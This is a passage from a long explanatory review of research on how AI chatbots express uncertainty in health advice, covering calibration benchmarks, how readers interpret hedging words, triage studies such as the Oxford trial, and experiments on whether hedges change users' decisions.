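Both models have since been replaced. The evidence on newer models mostly concerns percentages that researchers asked for, and the results vary considerably by company. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though it became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. Across models from six labs, 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence, which was at least 80%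 in 120 of them. When a model puts nearly every answer above 90%, as GPT-5.6-sol did, the reader gets little more information than a standing notice would give.

Better calibration is possible. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.8% of a set of chemistry questions correctly and that its average confidence was also 83.8%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.027. Many of the other models tested gave near-maximum confidence.

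Newer models are not always better in this respect. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The larger model in each generation did better than the smaller one, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, had the worst score of all at 0.367. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103.

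### Whether the words match the model's own confidence

A model's hedges may not correspond to its errors, either because the model has no internal sign of doubt or because its wording doesn't express the doubt it has. Researchers can't observe a model's confidence directly, so they estimate it, often by asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers contradict each other.

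In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used this method on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They calculated each model's average internal confidence when it used a given phrase, such as "I think". They wanted to know whether a model uses its hedges consistently, even if those hedges reflect a different level of confidence than they would from a person.

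The models were fairly consistent within one set of questions. The averages predicted internal confidence on new questions from the same set with an error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. On other sets the error was 12 to 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. "I think" can therefore mean quite different levels of confidence on different subjects.

The phrases also had similar average confidence levels, which made them hard to tell apart. Much of the apparent stability in how most models ranked them across question sets came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, a reader would learn more from whether an answer is hedged at all than from whether the hedge is "possibly" or "probably".

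Matching words to internal confidence would not always help the reader either. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long working before they answer. On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B got 11.2% right. Its working scored 0.545 on a scale of how decisive it sounded, while three estimates of its internal confidence ranged from 0.607 to 0.820. The model was overconfident, and yet by all three estimates its words sounded less sure than it was. Making them match would have made it sound even more certain. (These scores describe the steps of the working, some of which may have been right even when the final answer was wrong.)

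*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that training can bring a model's wording closer to its internal confidence, but this helps readers only if that confidence predicts errors well. Gani and colleagues found that the three estimates often disagreed about the same piece of working, so it is also hard to know how faithful a model's wording is.

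### How differently people read the same word

Even if a model used its hedges perfectly consistently, readers would disagree about what they meant. They disagree most about "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses as its benchmark an older review of 20 studies, which found that some people take the word to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50%. If a chatbot says it is "possible" that ibuprofen will raise someone's blood pressure, one reader may ignore the risk while another assumes the chance is about 50%.

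Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions of uncertainty. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. For "possible", the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. The models also gave higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable". If models use these words the same way when they write, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will think they are rarer than the model estimated.

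The better models at least use hedging words consistently. When Petridis and colleagues had GPT-5.5 turn a number into a word and later turn the word back into a number, the result differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, compared with 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Phrases such as "I believe" are just as open to interpretation. Tao and colleagues write that someone could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% or 70% confidence. Suppose checking the answer is half as much trouble as a mistake would be. A reader should then check it if they take the phrase to mean 30%, but not if they take it to mean 70%.

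Despite these differences, hedges can still help a reader judge whether an answer is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the average human reading of 115 expressions and used those averages to interpret hedges from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the wording separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, wrong answers tended to sound surer than right ones. They got better results when they based each expression's value on how often the model was right when using it. A company could do this for its own chatbot, but a user could hardly do it by hand.

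A word like "unlikely" can also describe either a risk that is well established as low or a low estimate based on very little, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to check. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, researchers gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the estimate was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, or 0.57 on a different measure of uncertainty. Like the other models, it mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how firm the estimate was. Giving the models the exact figures didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words.

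### What a signal is worth to people who make mistakes

A reader who decides to check may still get the answer wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) accounts for this by defining V(*x*) as the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI's calibrated estimate, *x*, of the probability that the statement is true. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

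Once V is known, it is possible to predict the value of a signal without testing it on people. Suppose a signal sorts statements into groups, where group *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the statements and has an average probability *x*ₖ. If *x̄* is the average over all statements, the gain in accuracy from showing people the signal is

Σₖ *p*ₖ V(*x*ₖ) − V(*x̄*).

A hedge is useless as a signal of error if it puts all answers in one group, as a notice on every answer does. It is also of little use if people do about equally well at each of the error probabilities it distinguishes.

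To estimate V, the economists had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, most of them with the help of an outside source. The probability estimates came from GPT-4o, and the researchers had calibrated them. When GPT-4o was completely undecided (*x* = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so their own efforts removed only about a quarter of the errors. If checks on the five open models were no better than that, the range in which a hedge matters would fall to between roughly 10% and 15% of the loss.

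When GPT-4o was more confident, below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had simply followed it.

The researchers then tried several signals on new participants. People told only the overall share of true statements were right 68.9% of the time. A "stoplight" signal with three levels raised this to 72.5%, and the full range of probabilities gave 72.3%, so the finer detail added nothing. In a system where the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing people the AI's exact estimates raised overall accuracy by just 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

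This result suggests that a few well-chosen phrases could be as useful as exact percentages. But the method assumes that the wording of a signal makes no difference beyond the probability it conveys. As a precaution, the researchers showed all their signals as numbers, including the stoplight. The word "possible" would break that assumption because it conveys different probabilities to different people. The result therefore supports three levels with agreed meanings more than it supports the hedges chatbots use now.

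Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of a better model, using their 2024 measurements of V. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search classified 86.4% of the statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o in the experiment. The estimated share of statements best left to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain from involving people fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. On this task, a model that hedged only where a person would be expected to do better would hedge about one answer in seven.

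## The work that a hedged answer leaves to the user

Suppose a chatbot tells the person on lisinopril that paracetamol "may be the safer choice, but I'm not sure". If they take the hedge seriously, they have up to six tasks to do to reach a decision and deal with its consequences, and the chatbot could have done several of them.

| Task | In the ibuprofen question | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply missing facts | Age, kidney disease, other tablets | Only the user has these facts, but the model can ask for them |
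| Judge how likely each possibility is | Harm to the kidneys, higher blood pressure, a serious cause for the back pain | Mostly the model |
| Find and read better sources | The labels of both drugs, the NHS pages | The model, if it can search the web, though the user may want to check what it found |
| Weigh the outcomes | A better night's sleep against a few days of higher blood pressure | The user, once someone has described the outcomes |
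| Choose | Paracetamol, ibuprofen, neither, or a call to the pharmacist | The user, though the model can recommend |
| Bear the result | The pain, any injury, and the knowledge of having chosen | Only the user |

"I'm not sure" can leave the user with all six. The conditional answer narrows the missing facts to three and does most of the estimating.

People can only supply the relevant facts about themselves if they know which facts matter. Someone who has never heard that diuretics and ibuprofen are a bad combination has no reason to mention a diuretic. They may not even know that they take one, because some tablets combine lisinopril with the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a Google Research paper, reports four studies with 163 participants in total, who valued a chatbot's questions about their situation even when these delayed the answer by several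 turns. In a blinded comparison, participants rated a chatbot that asked such questions as more helpful than one that didn't, but these ratings don't show that anyone made a better decision.

Few people seem to go looking for better sources. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what they read and 30 had followed it, so at least 18 followed it without checking. People checked and followed information from search engines and health websites more often, which suggests that many chatbot users did nothing with the answer.

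For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues interviewed 24 people in Germany while they used ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada to decide whether someone needed a doctor. The participants let the software gather and analyse information, but they combined the result with what they already knew and made the final decision themselves. Some found this too much. One said there could be so many diagnoses that they would see a doctor "before I go crazy". Another had been fairly sure the problem wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. People in this position often chose more urgent care, which passes the work on to a doctor.

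### The Oxford study

The best measurement of how people cope with this work is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

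The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the NHS website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

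| | A relevant condition | The right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario, no user | Named in 94.9% of cases | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with users | Mentioned in about 69% of cases | not reported |
| Final answers of people using the models | Named in under 34.5% of cases | under 44.2% |

Chatbot users did no better than the control group, which searched as it normally would. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

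The share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell by about 26 percentage points when the models had to rely on what users told them, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer. Users often left out the right condition even when it had come up in the conversation.

Bean and colleagues also measured how well people chose among the models' suggestions. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. That is less than five percentage points better than expected from picking at random among the models' suggestions, so people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones, even in such short lists.

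Some of the fall comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer lists were more likely to be correct, and users gave shorter lists than the models had given them. The count of suggestions also included every condition a response listed, which may include some it described as unlikely.

The researchers also replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, telling it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult the same three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. GPT-4o can't really set aside its medical knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about real patients. But it does suggest that a model could have done much of the choosing left to the participants.

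The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see how facts went missing. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two other users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only one of the two users had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain some of the difference. The scenario included that detail, but a person without medical training could easily think it unimportant.

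The study did not compare hedged answers with plain ones. Bean and colleagues write that the models typically gave users several options and left the final choice to them, which resembles the list of considerations about ibuprofen. They did not measure how tentative the wording was. A direct test would show two groups the same list of possible conditions but tell only one group which was most likely. The study shows that people do this work badly, but not how much of it hedging creates or whether people found it a strain.

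A firmer recommendation would have helped only when it was right. On their own, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, so a user who always followed them would still have been wrong 44% of the time. Most errors about where to seek care would have remained.

The participants were also role-playing. They had no pain or fear to distract them and had every relevant fact in writing, whereas a real patient has to notice the symptoms first. But a real patient has more reason to try hard.

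### Other trials and newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were already in use when the Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and they are far less capable than the chatbots of late 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the closest thing to a repeat. This trial compared people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published yet.

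Tests of newer products mostly leave out the user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* put 60 cases written by clinicians to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test forced the model to pick a letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. In its own experiments, more natural interaction raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. It also notes that whoever writes such a prompt has already done the "cognitive work of triage" by deciding which symptoms to include. A high score on this kind of test would therefore not show that a chatbot relieves ordinary users of that work. Newer models may well do so, particularly if they ask better questions, but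 nobody seems to have published a test of a late-2026 model with members of the public.

An earlier trial suggests that taking work away from users isn't enough. Kopka and colleagues asked 600 people how urgent a set of symptoms was, showed them a finished answer from ChatGPT or Ada, and asked again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants didn't have to supply facts or manage a conversation. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

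The difference came mainly from cases in which the patient could safely stay at home. Ada raised the share of these that people judged correctly from 13.1% to 36.9%, while ChatGPT lowered it from 16.3% to 8.1%. The drop with ChatGPT was probably due to the advice itself. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, which tested ChatGPT models without users, found that 88% of their errors overstated the urgency. With an ordinary prompt, the models recognised only 13.4% of the cases that needed no doctor. A chatbot that tells nearly everyone to see a doctor leaves users with less to work out, but many of them end up with an appointment they didn't need.

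### The strain of having decided

The person who asks for advice lives with the result whoever makes the decision, but who makes it affects how they feel afterwards. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) compares American and French parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had usually made it. The American parents expressed more guilt, doubt and anger, and the French parents were more likely to feel that things could not have gone otherwise.

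France and the United States differ in many ways besides who decides, so the researchers also asked volunteers to imagine such a case. Those who imagined making the choice themselves felt worse than those who imagined a doctor making it, largely because they saw themselves as the cause of the death. The American parents found the decision very painful, but they did not wish that the doctors had made it for them.

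*The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 people who had made treatment decisions for patients unable to decide for themselves. Most faced decisions at the end of a patient's life. At least a third suffered stress, guilt or doubt about whether they had chosen correctly, typically for months and sometimes for years. A few also reported benefits, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient. Many said that knowing what the patient would have wanted made the decision easier to bear.

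These are among the worst decisions people face, so the findings have little bearing on a question about a sore back. They are more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot whether to agree to stop a parent's dialysis. A list of considerations would leave that person with the whole decision. If the chatbot asked what the parent had said about treatment, the person would still have to decide, but they would have help working out what the parent wanted, and surrogates describe knowing this as a relief. Neither of these works addresses whether people feel more responsible after a hedged answer than after a plain recommendation.

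### Whether an adviser should recommend or only inform

Doctors have argued for decades about how much of a decision to leave to the patient. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four kinds of doctor. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best and steers the patient towards it. An informative doctor supplies the facts and leaves the patient to apply their own values. An interpretive doctor helps the patient work out their values, and a deliberative doctor also discusses which health-related values are worth pursuing. Emanuel and Emanuel preferred the deliberative doctor. A chatbot that lists considerations without giving a verdict behaves most like the informative doctor.

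The argument for only informing patients is that value choices belong to the person who will live with them. A doctor may know far more about kidneys than the patient does but not know how badly the patient has been sleeping. Because a recommendation carries authority, a patient may also follow it without noticing that it rests on the doctor's priorities instead of their own.

This is a good argument for leaving users to weigh the outcomes, but it doesn't justify leaving them the rest of the work. Having to discover for themselves that ibuprofen is risky with a diuretic does nothing for their autonomy. The argument also doesn't rule out recommendations. In *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy*, Quill and Brody (1996) argued that doctors who withhold their own view out of respect for patients' choices can leave them less able to choose well. They wanted doctors to make a recommendation,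 explain it, and discuss any disagreement openly. A chatbot could similarly recommend paracetamol "unless a better night's sleep matters more to you than a slightly higher reading". The user could then see which value judgment the advice depends on and reject it.

Patients and their families differ in how much they want doctors to guide decisions. Levinson and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,765 American adults for *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making*. Of these, 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. White and colleagues (2009), in *Are Physicians' Recommendations to Limit Life Support Beneficial or Burdensome?*, showed 169 relatives and other surrogates of intensive care patients two videos of a doctor talking to a family. The videos differed only in whether the doctor recommended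 limiting life support. Fifty-six percent preferred the video with the recommendation, and 42% preferred the one without it.

A chatbot that always makes a recommendation would therefore annoy a large minority of people, though slightly more would be let down if it never made one. It could ask each user whether they want a recommendation. However, people's answers about doctors may not apply to chatbots, because a patient who leaves a decision to a doctor is trusting someone who can lose their licence.

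Some people don't regard information alone as advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants expected a request for medical advice to end in a treatment. Several said that a consultation without a prescription had no value. A chatbot can't always meet that expectation, because sometimes no treatment is needed. But it can still make a definite recommendation, such as "you don't need any medicine for this", instead of only listing considerations.

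### Who is least able to do the work

A hedged answer causes the least trouble for people who can call a doctor friend or walk to a pharmacy, but many people turn to chatbots because they can't do either. According to a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reported in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), the growing use of chatbots for health questions is due more to poor access to care than to a liking for the technology. OpenAI figures reported by Digital Health Insights are consistent with this: roughly 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from remote communities. If the person with the sore back asks at eleven on a Saturday night, they may have to wait in pain until Monday to check with a pharmacist.

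*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, concluded that the language models in the studies it covered did not help people who were unsure whether they needed medical care to decide. The models were potentially useful to people who were already confident that they needed it, but those people presumably had less need of help with the decision.

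Education and health probably matter too. In the survey by Levinson and colleagues, better-educated and healthier people were more likely to want an active part in decisions. The survey measured preference rather than ability, but someone who is ill, tired or in pain has less energy for comparing drug labels. In the ibuprofen example, the work also grows with the danger. A healthy 45-year-old who takes only lisinopril has little to report, while a 78-year-old with weak kidneys who takes eight kinds of tablet has much more to report and much more to lose by leaving something out.

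Flashman (2026) argues in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that people in Britain should be taught to use chatbots better, but concedes that the NHS has no obvious mandate to train the public to use commercial products. Lessons might help, but they leave the work with the user, and the people who most need them may be the least likely to attend. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) argues instead that chatbots must get much better at asking for information that patients don't realise is relevant. For the ibuprofen question, this seems more practical, because it is easier to make one chatbot ask about diuretics than to teach everyone on lisinopril to mention them.

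## What people do after reading a hedged answer

A hedge can prevent a mistake only if the reader acts differently because of it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which reviews experiments with AI advice, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and changing a decision. A reader can do one without doing the next. Someone may doubt what a chatbot tells them about ibuprofen but never look it up, or may read the warning on the packet and take the tablet anyway. Nearly all the experiments in the review measured the final decision and few measured doubt, so when a hedge doesn't change the decision, researchers often can't tell whether readers missed it or noticed it and carried on.

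### The experiment by Kim and colleagues

In September 2023, Kim and colleagues gave 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory, and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had copied these answers, with small changes, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

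One group worked without AI, and another saw the system's answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No" but were otherwise unchanged. One of these groups saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers picked the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong.

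| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The group without AI never saw the system's answers, so its 58.4% shows how often people reached the same answer by themselves.

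Adding a few words of hedging to the start of half the answers raised accuracy by about nine points, which is encouraging for anyone who favours hedging. The added words contained no medical information and did not show which answers to distrust. Impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, but the changes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

People who saw first-person hedges did only about as well as people with no AI. The hedges mostly undid harm that the system had caused. The system was right only half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than a coin toss, so people would have lost nothing by ignoring it.

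Participants also agreed with 73.4% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. This figure overstates how much they deferred to the system, because half of its answers were right and people who never saw those answers gave the same ones 58.4% of the time. A more useful measure separates the questions the system got right from the ones it got wrong.

| What people saw | Gave the system's answer when it was right | Gave the system's answer when it was wrong |
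|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Unhedged answer, in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Unhedged answer, in the first-person group | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Unhedged answer, in the impersonal group | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

On the questions the system got wrong, people without AI made the same mistake 35.3% of the time. People who read an unhedged answer made it 67.0% of the time, and people who read a hedged answer made it 48.0% or 52.0% of the time, depending on the kind of hedge. Hedging removed roughly half to three-fifths of the extra errors. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis of only four questions, so the exact shares are uncertain.

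The claim that users follow the model anyway therefore overstates what this experiment found. Hedges stopped many people from accepting a wrong answer. But even with a hedge, between one in eight and one in six wrong answers led to a mistake that people would probably have avoided without AI.

First-person and impersonal hedges also seem to have worked differently. People in the first-person group became warier of the whole system. They accepted 56.4% of its unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67.0% in the group without hedges, and were less willing to use it in future. People in the impersonal group were more cautious only about the hedged answers. They agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant difference, whereas the first-person group's drop from 79.5% to 73.4% could be chance. Impersonal hedges therefore had a weaker effect when the researchers compared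 whole groups, but not when they compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of participants who read first-person hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who read impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Readers who blame the system have a reason to doubt its other answers too.

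In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, by contrast, hedging made people accept more of the unhedged errors. The studies used different systems and tasks, and it isn't clear which reaction is more common among people who use a chatbot every day.

### What readers did differently

Of the participants without AI, 92.9% said they had based their answers on their own internet search, compared with 19.1% of those with unhedged AI answers. Many of the others said they relied on the sources that the system linked to. Between 64% and 72% reported reading the links, but records show clicks on only 31% to 35% of questions. One participant said they assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

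A first-person hedge raised the share of people who did their own search from 23.0% to 34.1%, but about two-thirds still did not search. After a first-person hedge, 57.4% still said they had based their final answer at least partly on the system's, down from 73.2% without one.

The experiment is also one of the few to measure directly how much work a hedge leaves to the reader. People spent an average of 2.23 minutes on a question when the answer had an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes when it didn't, a difference of about 23 seconds. First-person hedges added about 11 seconds, which could be due to chance. If a hedge leaves the decision to the reader, these readers spent little extra time making it. But they were answering set questions for a flat $5, and someone deciding whether to take ibuprofen for their own sore back might take longer.

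A few participants read the hedges as critics do. One thought the system expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility" if it was wrong, and another thought its makers had programmed it to add a caveat to medical advice. Kim and colleagues point out that such readings may not make people more careful. Someone who takes "I'm not sure" for legal boilerplate has little reason to treat it as a warning about this answer. But most participants who saw hedges (102 of 186) thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, and that reading should lead people to check the answer.

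### When hedges help and when they hurt

Because the system was wrong so often, the experiment was a favourable setting for hedges. Hedges also put people off right answers, and this costs more as a system improves. Let *q* be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. Let *G* be the number of points by which a hedge raises readers' accuracy on wrong answers, and *H* the number by which it lowers their accuracy on right ones. The average effect of a hedge is

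*qG* − (1 − *q*)*H*,

which is positive when *q* > *H*/(*G* + *H*).

The second table gives both quantities when each hedged answer is compared with the unhedged answers in the same group. For first-person hedges, *G* is 8.4 points and *H* is 3.0, so a hedge helps if more than about 26% of hedged answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, *G* is 15.2 and *H* is 11.7, so the threshold is about 43%. In the experiment *q* was 50%, above both thresholds but not by much. Accuracy was only one or two points higher on hedged answers than on unhedged answers in the same group, and neither difference was significant.

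The five open models in *Wrong with Confidence* would pass easily because 64% of their hedged answers were wrong, but the more accurate model imagined earlier would fail because only 10.5% of its hedged answers were. On these figures, a first-person hedge would lower readers' accuracy by about 1.8 points and an impersonal one by about 8.9 points.

This rough calculation comes from a small experiment and assumes that people would react to an accurate system as they did to one that was wrong half the time. It also counts every mistake equally. Someone who rejects good advice about ibuprofen and asks a pharmacist loses ten minutes, while someone who accepts bad advice could damage their kidneys, so a hedge could be worth having even if it lowered the number of right answers. Still, the calculation shows why the 2023 result is a poor argument for adding more hedges to a good model. As a model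 improves, its hedges need to be more concentrated on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Later experiments on how to show doubt

Researchers have since varied where and how a system indicates uncertainty, and some formats have backfired. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared uncertainty marks on individual words, on the relations an answer asserts, and on the whole answer. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at spotting its errors, possibly because marking a few words makes the rest look verified.

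People who saw marks on relations clicked on fewer links, did fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI, although they didn't agree with it more often. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. A mark on the whole answer, which is the closest of the three to "I'm not sure", lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. This kind of mark might leave users more worried but no more accurate, which is what critics of hedging complain about.

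Another way to handle a doubtful detail is to make it vaguer. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 people, who each answered questions after reading four AI-generated texts. One version highlighted the doubtful parts, another removed them, and a third replaced them with something vague but true, such as "moving to another country in the 1950s" instead of "moving to Paris in 1950". People trusted the AI more when it removed the doubtful parts or made them vaguer than when it highlighted them, and they rated the answers as equally good.

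Vague wording is useful if the detail doesn't matter, but in medical advice it could leave out what the reader needs. "Ibuprofen can interact with some medicines" is true, but someone who takes a diuretic can't tell from it that they are at risk. Do and Geyer measured trust, which is a poor guide to whether people decide well. In the earlier experiment, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen on the system. A company that tested its wording by asking users how much they trusted the answers would tend to choose the vague version.

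*But it sounded confident* found that tentative phrasing had a weak effect on how people saw a medical chatbot. Because this result is about perception, it doesn't contradict the changes in behaviour that Kim and colleagues found, but it suggests that readers can easily overlook a hedge.

### Hedges in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes, unlike experiments, where participants know that someone is studying their answers. It covered 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from one collection of conversations that users had shared publicly and another of conversations that users had agreed to contribute to research.

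A language model classified users' messages as checking if they asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), challenging if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and accepting if they simply went on. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges in which the chatbot had made a checkable claim and the user had responded to it.

Answers with uncertainty wording got slightly more of both reactions. Biswas and Lin report a ratio of 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging, each relative to accepting:

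ratio for checking = [P(check) / P(accept) with uncertainty wording] ÷ [P(check) / P(accept) without it]

A ratio of 1 would mean the wording made no difference. The estimates adjust for the topic, the length of the answer, the model and several other factors.

Suppose that for every 100 users who accept an answer without uncertainty wording, 18 check it and 22 challenge it, which roughly matches the overall rate. Applying the ratios for answers with uncertainty wording gives about 20 who check and 23 who challenge. The share of users who check or challenge the answer would rise from 28.6% to 29.9%, or about one more user for every 75 answers.

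The association also varied with the task. When people wanted technical help, uncertainty wording was associated with more checking (ratio 1.08) and less challenging (0.86). Users may have taken it as an invitation to work on the problem together. When people wanted practical guidance, probably the category closest to a question about ibuprofen, the ratios were 0.99 for checking and 1.04 for challenging, and neither was distinguishable from 1.

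Explicit suggestions to check something had a ratio of 1.23, and suggestions to seek confirmation had a ratio of 1.24. This may be because people respond better to being told what to do than to an expression of doubt. But Biswas and Lin did not assign the wording at random, and chatbots may suggest checking mainly when a question is already difficult or contentious.

The true effect could be larger than the study found. The software flagged any answer that contained uncertainty wording, even a "may be" in a side remark, and in a small manual check only 72% of the flagged answers expressed uncertainty. Mislabelled answers tend to pull a ratio towards 1, which means no difference. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't show how people respond to the latest models.

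A more serious problem is that the records contain only what users typed into the chat. If the person on lisinopril reads "I'm not sure", rings a pharmacist and never returns to the conversation, the data doesn't include the exchange because there is no next message. If they return after the call and ask about something else, that message may be counted as acceptance or excluded as irrelevant. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge made people more likely to search the internet, a check that chat records miss. The small ratios are good evidence that users rarely argue with the chatbot over a hedge, but they only weakly support the conclusion that users ignore it.

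The checks that do appear in the records may not be worth much either. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the system that gave the doubtful answer. Nor could users often follow a link to something better: 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. (Some of the chatbots may have shown sources on screen that the records left out.)

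How much users questioned answers depended more on the conversation than on the wording. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation predicted users' reactions better than all the measured features of the answers did, though neither set predicted them well. A hedge seems to have a small influence on people who are already inclined to question or accept an answer.

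### Why an available answer is hard to set aside

Even in the experiment where first-person hedges worked best, people accepted many wrong answers. Two studies from 2026 help explain why, although neither tested hedges. Both show how strongly an AI's advice influences people when it isn't hedged.

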